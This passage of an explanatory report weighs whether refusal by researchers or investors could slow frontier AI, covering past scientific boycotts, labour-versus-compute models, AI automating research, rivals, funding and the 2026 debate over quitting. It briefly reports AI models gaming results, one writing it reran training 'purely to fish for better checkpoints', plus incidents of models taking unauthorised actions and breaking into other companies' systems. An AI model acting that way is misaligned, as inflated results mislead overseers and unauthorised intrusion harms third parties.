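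In 2023 two former Israeli government scientists and a colleague founded Stardust. The company is developing its own reflective particle and the equipment to spread it, and hopes to sell both to governments. By October 2025 it had raised $75 million. Stardust said it would not deploy the particles without a government's request, but it intended to test them outdoors.

In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder, also changed course and announced nearly £57 million for research on cooling the planet, including some small outdoor experiments. Opponents had kept experiments rare for more than a decade, but they had not reduced interest in the subject, and funding was growing quickly.

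### Why some norms held longer than others

Five cases are too few to prove what makes a norm last, and they differ in many ways. They do point to some conditions that seem to help:

| | Sharp line | Visible compliance | Gatekeepers enforce it | Tolerable cost of refusing | Few outside funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-defence pledge | Yes | Partly | No | For professors | No |
| Elsevier boycott | Mostly | Yes | Only in the Netherlands | For some | No |
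| *Nature Machine Intelligence* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Editing embryos for birth | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Until about 2025 |
| Outdoor geoengineering | Disputed | Mostly | Yes, at universities | For most | Until about 2023 |

People can recognise a violation when a norm draws a clear line. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is unmistakable, but scientists could argue about whether SCoPEx's balloon test was a geoengineering experiment. Even the Elsevier pledge became unclear once the publisher offered journals that anyone could read for free.

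People also need to see whether others are complying, because their own willingness depends on it, and public evidence doesn't help if nobody looks at it. Journal articles carry names and dates, so anyone could have checked whether signers of the Elsevier pledge were keeping it, but nobody published a count for four years.

The clearest difference is enforcement. In the three pledges, the signers mostly had to rely on each other, and people who hadn't signed kept providing the money or publishing the papers. In the other two cases, a researcher needed the cooperation of a clinic, a university, a regulator or a launch site operator, and any of them could refuse. Gatekeepers don't have to be governments, as the Dutch universities showed, but they must control something the researcher needs.

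Researchers are more likely to join a refusal, and to keep it up, when they give up little by refusing. Physicists with other grants could turn down SDI money for years, while an engineer who quit a laboratory job would soon have wanted it back. But refusing may also be easy because the refuser wasn't contributing much. The *Nature Machine Intelligence* boycott was easy to keep partly because its signers didn't need to publish there and the journal could run without their papers.

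Outside funders can undo all of this. Stardust's investors don't need a research council's approval or a university post. If they expect governments to buy the particles one day, they can accept the disapproval of several hundred academics.

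## Whether refusal by researchers or investors could slow frontier AI

Frontier AI has most of the features that made earlier refusals fail. It has rich outside funders, several companies at about the same level, and a product that can do a growing part of the researchers' own work. For a refusal by researchers to slow it, five things would have to be true:

1. Progress depends on a fairly small number of people who are hard to find.
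2. Enough of those people would refuse.
3. Neither other people nor AI would replace them.
4. Rival companies and countries would not fill the gap.
5. The delay would last long enough to matter.

The claim about scarce people is the strongest, at least if "small" is left vague. The claim about rivals is the weakest, and the claim about replacement gets weaker as AI improves. Investors should be considered separately because they may withdraw for reasons unrelated to conscience.

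### How much progress depends on people

A company that builds frontier models needs researchers and computing power, meaning chips and the time to run them. The researchers think of ways to make a model learn better, test them in experiments, and use the best ones in a very large training run.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how much of each input, such as staff and computing, frontier AI companies use. Their total staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, according to a 2024 estimate. OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its 2024 research and development computing for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. The companies evidently think that people with ideas to test are worth paying for. But the staff figures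 cover all employees, so they don't show how many people progress depends on.

Other evidence suggests that computing matters more. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used the test scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much of each score came from training computing, from methods the whole field shared, and from know-how particular to one company. Computing accounted for 77 per cent of the best model's score in the first year and 88 per cent at the end of the period, after the computing used to train the top model had grown almost 5,000-fold. Shared improvements in method had the same effect as multiplying computing by only 7.5.

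Researchers still matter despite these results. Somebody had to get a training run 5,000 times larger to work, and statistical comparisons of this kind tend to attribute the effect of their skill to computing power. The data also stop in early 2025.

One simple way to estimate how much a refusal by researchers would slow AI is to assume that the pace of progress is proportional to *L*^(1−*a*) × *K*^*a*, where *L* is the number of researchers and *K* is the amount of computing. The exponent *a* lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that computing matters more. If *a* = 0.6 and 20 per cent of researchers leave while computing stays the same, the pace falls by about 8.5 per cent (0.8^0.4 ≈ 0.915), so progress that would have taken a year takes about 13 months.

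Company budgets offer a rough check on *a*. A company that spends its money well keeps hiring until another dollar of salary brings as much progress as another dollar of computing. Under this formula, such a company spends a fraction *a* of its budget on computing. If salaries are a third of the budget, *a* is about 0.67, and losing a fifth of researchers slows progress by 7.2 per cent.

The formula assumes that chips can replace people to a moderate degree. A more general version lets that vary:

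pace = (*a* × *K*^*r* + (1 − *a*) × *L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/*s*

Here *L* and *K* are fractions of their present levels, and *s* is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs uses *s* per cent more computing per researcher. When *s* is 0.5, *r* is −1, and losing a fifth of researchers slows progress by 9.1 per cent, to 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 0.8) = 0.909 of its present pace. As *s* approaches 1, the general formula turns into the simple one.

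| How well computing replaces people | Slowdown if 20% refuse | If 50% refuse | If 90% refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily (*s* = 2.58) | 8.2% | 21.6% | 44.5% |
| Moderately (*s* = 1) | 8.5% | 24.2% | 60.2% |
| Poorly (*s* = 0.5) | 9.1% | 28.6% | 78.3% |
| Not at all (*s* = 0) | 20% | 50% | 90% |

If nearly all researchers refuse, the slowdown depends heavily on how easily a company can replace them with chips. A company that can do this easily keeps more than half its old pace with a tenth of its researchers. If only a fifth refuse, how easily they can be replaced makes little difference, unless replacing them is almost impossible.

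Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure *s*, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers' labor, at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got two opposite answers. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. On their own, these changes give *s* = 2.58, which would mean easy substitution. But frontier models also grew, so the cost of a nearly full-size experiment rose faster than wages, and the companies kept paying for such experiments. If researchers need these experiments, the estimate of *s* is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution.

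Both estimates are uncertain. Each rests on 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing for experiments. They don't claim to know which of their two models is right.

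If computing can't replace people at all, the result also depends on which of the two is in short supply. The last row of the table is calculated for a company that has exactly as many researchers as its chips can keep busy. If a company's researchers are already waiting for chips, the first few departures don't slow its research.

Even so, in all these versions, losing a large share of researchers would slow the work noticeably. Losing half of them would reduce the pace by a fifth or by half, depending on the version.

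### Whether enough researchers would refuse

Many AI researchers are worried about where the work is going. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent put a 5 per cent chance on advances in AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that more senior employees are more concerned.

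Most of these people still go to work. Marks says companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear less responsible competitors. A company with that fear is like the player in Katja Grace's two-player game who would rather hold back but builds because the other player is building. More than 1,300 people had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter by September 2026, but they did not promise to stop.

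Surveys of researchers' worries are therefore a poor guide to how many would refuse. Pollsters would learn more by asking researchers what share of their colleagues would have to stop before they did. If many gave a figure such as 30 per cent, the field might be closer to a refusal than it looks.

People who do abandon AI projects usually have more ordinary reasons. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) identified 91 cases in a public database of AI incidents in which an organisation had given up an AI system. They collected 17 more cases by surveying people who work on AI systems. In 12 of these the organisation had stopped, and in the other five it carried on although the respondent thought it should have stopped.

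| Reason | Public incidents (91) | Survey cases (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Problems in development, such as poor data or performance | 23 | 14 |
| Lack of money, skills, computing or time | 4 | 9 |
| Changes in the organisation's priorities | 10 | 9 |
| Objections from users, staff or the public | 45 | 8 |
| Legal concerns | 37 | 1 |

A case could have several reasons, so the columns add up to more than the number of cases. Most of the difference between the columns comes from how Chappidi and Singh found the cases. People add a system to an incident database because it has caused a scandal, and 85 per cent of those systems were already in use when their owners dropped them. The survey includes projects that organisations dropped before anyone outside had heard of them. It is small and mostly concerns modest tools such as chatbots and software that summarises notifications,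 so we can't infer from it what a frontier company would do. But one respondent's organisation had tried to build its own large language model to compete with industry. It gave up because of technical problems, changed priorities and a lack of resources, and ethical concerns played no part.

Stated reasons for abandoning a project can also mislead. Stanford researchers took down a language model called Alpaca after critics complained about misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it running. Organisations also often resume projects they have abandoned. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, then continued in Pittsburgh. Some survey respondents said they would return to their abandoned projects if they had more time or staff.

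Refusing would also be expensive for many frontier researchers. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026 at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Anyone paid partly in shares has a strong reason to stay until they can sell them, after which they will be better able to afford to leave.

Slowing progress by a quarter would require about half of all frontier researchers to refuse, according to the middle row of the earlier table. There is no sign of refusal on that scale. But refusal can spread quickly once people see others joining, so the small number who have refused so far doesn't rule out a larger movement.

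### Whether other people would replace them

If a company lost a fifth of its staff overnight but kept hiring fast enough to double or triple in size each year, it would be back to its old size in two to four months. If it lost half, it would need eight months to a year. It would still be smaller than if nobody had left, and the newcomers would have a lot to learn, but the shortage would be temporary.

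That calculation is most accurate when few people refuse. If half the researchers in the field stopped, each company would be looking for replacements among people who had also refused or had never worked on a frontier model. As with the sleep pill, each refusal has a larger effect when more people refuse.

A company could also make up for lost researchers with more computing. In the simple formula, 16 per cent more computing would restore the pace after a fifth of researchers leave. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and a company whose computing grew at that rate would have the extra 16 per cent in about six weeks. It would have bought those chips anyway, so it would still be behind where it would have been without the departures. But outsiders would see the company moving as fast as before, which could discourage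 anyone thinking of joining the refusal.

### Whether AI would replace them

AI now does much of the routine work at frontier companies. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* tracks how much OpenAI's researchers use programs that write and run code on their own. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on such programs had grown 100-fold in six months, which is also a doubling about once a month.

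More use of AI doesn't necessarily mean more research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Claude models. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Technical workers in an earlier METR survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in mid-2026 as in 2024, but much of research is deciding what code to write.

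*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether a model could make a discovery from start to finish. Owen and Bye chose a training method that human researchers had recently published and two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen. They gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and asked it to invent a method that beat an existing one. Sol recovered 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older ideas, and Fable 5 made no real improvement.

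Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. In its working, Fable 5 wrote that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The human researchers had to check everything. Newer models did better, but their training data probably included descriptions of the human method, and they still didn't fully match that method.

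Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, tested a wider range of work, with 45 tasks from about 60 AI researchers. Each task had a starting score and a best possible score, and Yi and Gosai measured how much of the gap a model could close. The strongest of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7 per cent of the gap on average. On pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2 per cent. These figures may understate AI's ability, because the best possible score was often perfection, such as 100 per cent accuracy, which a human team might not have come close to either. But the results agree with *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which describes two case studies and argues that agents do best where success is easy to verify.

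For now, a frontier company could not replace most of its researchers with AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had built what it calls an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue, and decided whether to scale up or pause.

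### Why automation weakens a refusal over time

AI weakens a refusal by researchers when it can do research without human supervision. Tools that only make each researcher faster don't have this effect, because if everyone works twice as fast, losing a fifth of the people still means losing a fifth of the work.

Whitfill and Wu represent this by adding the AI's work to the humans'. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and an AI that does as much research as another 100. If 20 people leave, total effort falls from 200 to 180, and by the simple formula progress slows by 4.1 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent without the AI. If the AI does the work of 900 researchers, the same 20 departures slow progress by only 0.8 per cent. A company can also run more copies of its AI as soon as it has the chips, whereas a new researcher takes years to train.

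Before that point, though, automation could make some people harder to replace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of interdependent tasks, some of which only humans can do. The share of human-only tasks shrinks as AI improves, but as long as any remain, they can delay the rest.

Suppose a project takes ten weeks of coding and two weeks of deciding what to test. If half the people who make those decisions leave and deciding takes twice as long, the project takes 14 weeks instead of 12, or 17 per cent longer. If AI cuts the coding to one week, the same departures lengthen the project from three weeks to five, or by 67 per cent. The company would try to move its idle programmers into deciding what to test, but some of them might not be good at it.

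A refusal by the right people might be more effective in 2027 than it was in 2023, then have almost no effect once AI can also make the decisions those people make. The people who check an AI's results are also hard to do without as long as models inflate their own findings, but if these people leave, the company may continue with worse checks.

OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though such targets can slip. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated a roughly 30 per cent chance that Google DeepMind will report reaching its own thresholds for automated AI research by late 2027. Even so, anyone who plans to slow AI by withholding their labour probably has a few years at most, and perhaps much less.

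Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI progress could soon speed up without any more people or chips. Their calculation multiplies three numbers:

- how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort: about 1
- how strongly better algorithms raise a model's capability: about 6.5
- how much one more point on an index of capability raises research productivity: about 9 per cent, or 0.09

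The product is about 0.6. Above 1, each improvement would help produce a larger one, and progress could accelerate by itself. Reaching 1 would take a productivity gain of about 15 per cent per point instead of 9. The estimates are rough, and the gain has been rising. While the product stays below 1, companies still need a growing supply of people or computing to keep up their pace, so withholding either can still slow them down.

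### Whether rivals would fill the gap

If researchers at one company refuse, its competitors can overtake it within months. In Yi and Gosai's tests, Anthropic's best model closed 27.4 per cent of the gap, compared with 29.7 per cent for OpenAI's. Axios notes that *Pacing the Frontier* itself says competition prevents any company from slowing down alone.

A refusal across all the leading companies would be harder to get round, but other developers are close behind them. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how long these models took to match the scores of earlier closed models. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used two other measures and put the gap at about four months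 in September. The gap is wider for some skills, such as cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind.

These gaps are between released models, and the leaders usually have better ones in development. OpenAI told reporters in September that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The followers may therefore trail the leaders' unreleased models by more than the published figures.

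The gap also doesn't show how fast the followers would move alone. They can read the leaders' papers, hire their former staff and train models on their outputs. They also learn from a leader's success which expensive ideas are worth trying. If the leaders stopped, much of this help would stop too.

Suppose that every leading company stops on the same day and that the followers are three months behind:

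- If the followers keep up their full speed, they pass the old frontier after three months. Two years later, AI is three months behind where it would have been.
- If they move at half speed without anyone to copy, they need six months to reach the old frontier. Two years later, AI is 15 months behind.

A refusal could thus have a much larger effect than the three-month gap implies, but only if the followers depend heavily on the leaders. There is little evidence on this. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how cheaper systems catch up with the frontier, notes that catching up could slow substantially if leading companies kept their innovations to themselves. Mertens and colleagues found that some methods spread through the whole field, but that developers differ widely in how efficiently they use computing.

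A shortage of computing power may hold followers back more than a lack of ideas. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a developer without rapidly growing computing power is likely to fall behind at the frontier. Matching an old result takes much less computing. Among the major developers, the amount needed to reach one fixed score fell 50-fold over the study period. Followers could reach today's frontier with fairly little computing but might struggle to go far beyond it. If the leaders stopped buying chips, however, their rivals could buy them instead.

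A norm among researchers in San Francisco and London would also have to reach people in Beijing, or Chinese companies would carry on. Scientists did agree across borders about mirror life, but few people wanted it, whereas many governments and companies expect to gain a great deal from frontier AI. This premise is the weakest because worried American researchers can try to persuade their own colleagues but have much less influence over competitors abroad.

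### How long the delay would last

Suppose half the researchers at every leading company refuse for two years, nobody replaces them, and no rival overtakes. By the simple formula, the field makes about 18 months of progress in those 24 months, a delay of six months. If only a fifth refuse, the delay is two months. If computing can't replace people at all, the delays grow to 12 months and about five months. Replacements and rivals would shorten all these delays.

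The value of a few months' delay depends on how people use it. A safety team could use two extra months to test a model its company was about to release. Governments are slower, as the long waits for new US policies on gain-of-function research showed, so a six-month delay would help most if a law or an international agreement were already nearly finished.

Researchers who refuse to work on frontier AI also do not stop the supply of chips. If the stock of computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, those who return after a year away will have more than three times as much available. Researchers who stayed can meanwhile use it to train larger models with existing methods. Unlike in the AI winters, however, much of the supply now depends on investors who are betting on AI itself.

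### Who pays for frontier AI

Money pays for both researchers and chips, so losing funding can slow progress more than losing researchers alone. In the simple formula, halving the number of researchers slows progress by 24 per cent, halving computing slows it by 34 per cent, and halving both slows it by 50 per cent.

Outside investment still pays for most of the spending at specialist AI companies, Cunningham and colleagues note, even though the companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's August revenue at an annual rate of more than $65 billion. Google and Meta are less exposed to investors withdrawing because they can pay for AI out of their advertising profits.

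Axios calls the construction of data centres and other AI equipment the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. It also reports that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market's value is tied to expectations about AI, and that a record third of US wealth depends on those shares. A loss of confidence would therefore hurt many people who have never deliberately invested in AI, so governments would be under pressure to prevent one.

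Both leading specialist companies have been preparing to go public. Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026 and was reportedly aiming to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. According to FutureSearch, it had not set a price by mid-October. OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of more than $1 trillion, but Nolan reported in September that its offering had slipped towards 2027.

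At $2 trillion, Anthropic would be worth about 30 times its annual revenue. Investors would be paying mainly for future growth, so if they came to expect less of it, the company's value could fall sharply even if its current customers stayed.

### Moral refusal and loss of confidence

An investor who objects to frontier AI can refuse to buy newly issued shares, which is a stronger act than selling shares they already own. But as with divestment, other investors would probably buy the shares instead unless most of the market also refused.

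If one investor stays away because AI companies look unlikely to earn enough, other investors have the same reason to stay away. A loss of confidence therefore also discourages the people who might have replaced those who left, which a moral objection seldom does.

Close competition could cause such a loss. Cloutier and colleagues describe a growing fear that open-weight models will make AI a commodity, which customers buy from the cheapest seller. That would be disastrous for the leading companies' profit margins. In September Mozilla put the best open-weight model three points behind the leading closed model on one widely used index, at 60 per cent of the price. If customers decide that the cheaper model is good enough, investors will have less reason to fund the next frontier model.

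The followers can carry on work that researchers refuse to do, which makes the refusal less effective. But they may also take much of the profit from being first, which makes investors more likely to withdraw.

A loss of confidence is more likely than moral refusal to spread widely enough to slow frontier AI. The history of technology has more examples of it, including the AI winters, and Chappidi and Singh's survey found resource constraints three times as often as ethical concerns. A loss of confidence did not look imminent in autumn 2026, when investors were still discussing a $2 trillion valuation. Revenue that triples every year also gives investors a good reason to keep investing and makes companies less dependent on outside money.

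If investors did withdraw, progress would probably slow but not stop. The chips companies had already bought would keep running, and Google, Meta and the Chinese government could continue to pay for research. But the rapid growth in computing power would be hard to sustain, and Mertens and colleagues think frontier progress may slow significantly without it. Investors could also return quickly if a new model proved very profitable.

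Safety concerns might contribute to a financial withdrawal even if few investors share them. In summer 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training to investigate incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions during tests. The pauses were short, and both companies were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time. A more serious accident could bring lawsuits, lost customers and strict new rules, which would give investors who had ignored the moral argument a financial reason to leave.

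A shortage of money could slow frontier AI but also lead companies to take less care over each new model. A company that has to cut costs might keep the researchers who improve its products and dismiss those who study risks, since the first group brings in revenue sooner. It might also release models earlier to earn money from them.

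## Whether worried staff at AI companies should leave, stay or organise

Few investors have moral objections to frontier AI, but many of the people building it worry about where it leads. These workers can quit, stay and argue for more caution, or organise with colleagues to bargain with their employer.

The economist Albert Hirschman compared leaving an organisation ("exit") with trying to change it from inside ("voice") in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Voice is usually more effective when the person could leave. But exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to go. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the customers who would have complained loudest had already switched.

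Hirschman also described how people can become trapped in a dangerous organisation. If it can harm everyone, leaving doesn't protect them from the harm, so they may stay to prevent something worse. The more dangerous the organisation becomes, the more they feel needed there and the harder it gets to leave. A researcher who thinks an AI company might cause a catastrophe is in much the same position, and may or may not be right that staying prevents something worse.

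### The letter and the resignations of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter asking the US government for tools to pace AI, was an example of voice. It had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 28 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and eventually more than 1,300. The signers were worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them, and they wanted the effort to be international.

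The letter's signers did not offer to stop working, and they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An employee takes little risk by signing a letter that the boss has signed, so the signatures are poor evidence of how many people would defy their employers.

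On 7 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on social media. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. About 100 million people saw the posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

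Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead safety teams at Anthropic, then publicly agreed with much of this while keeping their jobs. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here", and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Marks wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Nolan reported. One person's exit led two of those who stayed to speak up, whereas Hirschman worried that exit would deprive an organisation of its critics.

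Shaya Zarkesh, who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, quit at about the same time as Coxon and explained why in November, in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Sofia Liguori, a theoretical physicist, resigned from Google DeepMind because she thought its military contracts did not require enough human oversight of decisions to kill. She also published her employment contract, which barred her from criticising the company for life. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company is now looking to amend that clause.

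By late November Anthropic had brought in outside evaluators, delayed its next large training run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. Zarkesh calls these meaningful sacrifices. OpenAI had published closely guarded figures on how well its models predict text, which companies might use to agree on a pace of development. But these steps also followed the July letter and several incidents in which AI models broke into other companies' systems, so it is unclear how much the resignations contributed.

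### Scott Alexander's case against quitting

That autumn the blogger Scott Alexander, who has written about the dangers of AI for many years, argued that too many people were telling AI staff to quit. His essay *Against SURA* takes its name from the position it opposes, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition, which has three parts:

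- AI companies that take the danger seriously must stop, even if they expect their rivals to continue.
- Employees who take it seriously should quit, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its competitors.
- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if other countries carry on.

Alexander's own first choice is a global pause. The argument against quitting is about what happens if there isn't one, and it runs roughly as follows:

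1. A global pause would be best, and people should try to get one, but it probably won't happen.
2. Most of the futures that go well will therefore depend on a fallback. The more careful companies build up a lead, pause among themselves just before AI becomes truly dangerous, and spend the lead on making it safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.
3. The fallback works only if careful companies are ahead and employ people who care about safety.
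4. Resignations and one-sided halts remove those people, or put those companies behind.
5. They don't improve the chance of a global pause by enough to make up for this, and may even reduce it.

The strength of this argument depends heavily on how well the fallback would work. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a global pause, and things go well 90 per cent of the time with a pause and 50 per cent with the fallback. The overall chance of a good outcome is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 54 per cent, and 45 of those 54 points come from the fallback. If resignations cut the fallback's chance of success by a tenth, to 45 per cent, they would have to double the chance of a pause to 20 per cent to keep the overall chance at 54 per cent.

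Now suppose the fallback would work only 10 per cent of the time, and resignations would cut that by a tenth, to 9 per cent. To break even, the resignations would only have to raise the chance of a pause from 10 to about 11 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they help explain why people who expect the fallback to fail are much more willing to tell others to quit.

### Whether quitting damages the fallback

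Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts the first two premises and calls them Alexander's strongest point. He objects mainly to the fourth. He agrees that the fallback would suffer if every careful person left, but thinks a few more departures might help or hurt it, and he expects reasonable forms of SURA to improve even the fallback's chances. He also thinks that quitting a leading company and raising the alarm "obviously works", and that campaigning from outside complements preparing from inside.

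Coxon's resignation fits this view fairly well. Losing one researcher can hardly have affected Anthropic's lead, but an enormous number of people read the warning. Later resignations will probably get less attention. The fiftieth researcher to leave takes as much work away from the company as the first, but may not make the news. Despite the attention to Coxon's warning, no global pause had followed by early December.

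The effect on the fallback also depends on who quits. If the head of a safety team leaves, the company may become less careful, since successors tend to be less worried. SURA's demand that safety staff quit too is therefore its hardest part to defend. The case of a capabilities researcher is harder to judge, because the same work helps a careful company stay ahead and brings dangerous AI closer. Mowshowitz argues that capabilities work uses up time that everyone needs, including people preparing for the fallback.

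Mowshowitz also disagrees with Alexander about who has to prove their case. He thinks stopping is the obvious response if you are helping to build something that might kill everyone, and that you need a very good reason to carry on. Alexander's argument might be such a reason, but only for someone who is fairly confident that their company would use its lead well.

### A pause by one company

A company can also pause without losing its staff. Irving (2026) proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a leading company announce a halt to its large training runs, and perhaps to smaller experiments on capabilities. The company would move the affected researchers to safety work and to improving existing products. If other companies did not pause in response, it would resume training.

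Much of Alexander's objection doesn't apply to this plan, because the careful people stay at the company, and the company keeps earning money and can rejoin the race. The company also doesn't have to agree with its rivals on what "pause" means before it starts, because it can define the pause by its own teams and projects.

If the leading AI company paused for a month without slowing its competitors, it would lose about a third of its lead over the best open-weight model, which is only about three months behind. Its nearest competitor might overtake it. Whether a pause is worth that loss depends on how likely the others are to pause too, and nobody has tested this.

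Deciding when to resume may be harder than pausing. Suppose a rival announces that it has stopped large training runs but keeps hiring researchers and buying chips. It would be unclear whether the rival had paused. Irving points out that companies seldom act on evidence this ambiguous, and so doubts Alexander's view that a conditional pause is simply easier to get than an unconditional one. Managers judging the rival would also have a commercial reason to conclude that it was cheating.

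Anthropic has taken some of these steps by delaying a training run and moving researchers to safety work. But according to Zarkesh, it has dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Amodei wrote in November that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the offer of a deal is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing. The fallback is much like Alexander's, but in Alexander's plan the careful companies keep racing until the last moment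 instead of pausing first.

### Whether the fallback is just another race

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the fallback amounts to joining the race. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compares it with an openly nationalistic call for American companies to build powerful AI first. Alexander's version is more thoughtful, but Buterin calls the two "basically the exact same thing". In both, people who consider themselves good speed up so that they will be strong enough to do good later.

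Buterin's objection draws on Alexander's own earlier essays, which urged people to follow rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them. The fallback does badly by that standard. If three companies each believe they are the most careful and all follow the fallback, each speeds up to get ahead of the other two, and perhaps none gains a lead it could use to work on safety.

This shows that the fallback is a bad plan for everyone to follow, but not what a careful company should do if the others are going to race anyway. Alexander's reply, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, is mainly about that situation. He would still prefer governments to agree on a pause or, failing that, the most careful companies to agree on one among themselves. But if people try their hardest to strike a bargain and cannot, he doesn't think the better side should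 surrender.

Alexander offers several comparisons. He thinks war is evil, but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons, but wouldn't ask one to do so while its enemies kept theirs. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and stays on Twitter, which he hates, because otherwise bad people would dominate it.

Ben Pace replies with comparisons in which the better side's method is itself the danger. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens is arming itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it manages to stop the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

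Pace has found a weakness in Alexander's comparisons. Ukraine's army does not risk killing everyone on Earth by winning, whereas a careful AI company might. But the government in Pace's story can arrest both groups, while an AI company employee can weaken only one side. The story is therefore a good argument for governments to restrain all the companies, which Alexander also wants, but it is less useful to an employee deciding what to do.

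Another of Pace's examples is closer to that employee's choice. You work on AI safety at a company whose rival is building a doomsday device, and your company decides to build one too because its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. Whether you should stay depends heavily on how much safer your company would be than its rival. If it would be ten times less likely to cause a disaster, there is a serious case for helping it win, but if it would be only a little less likely, speeding up the race could easily do more harm than its extra care prevents.

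### How the need to lead affects judgement

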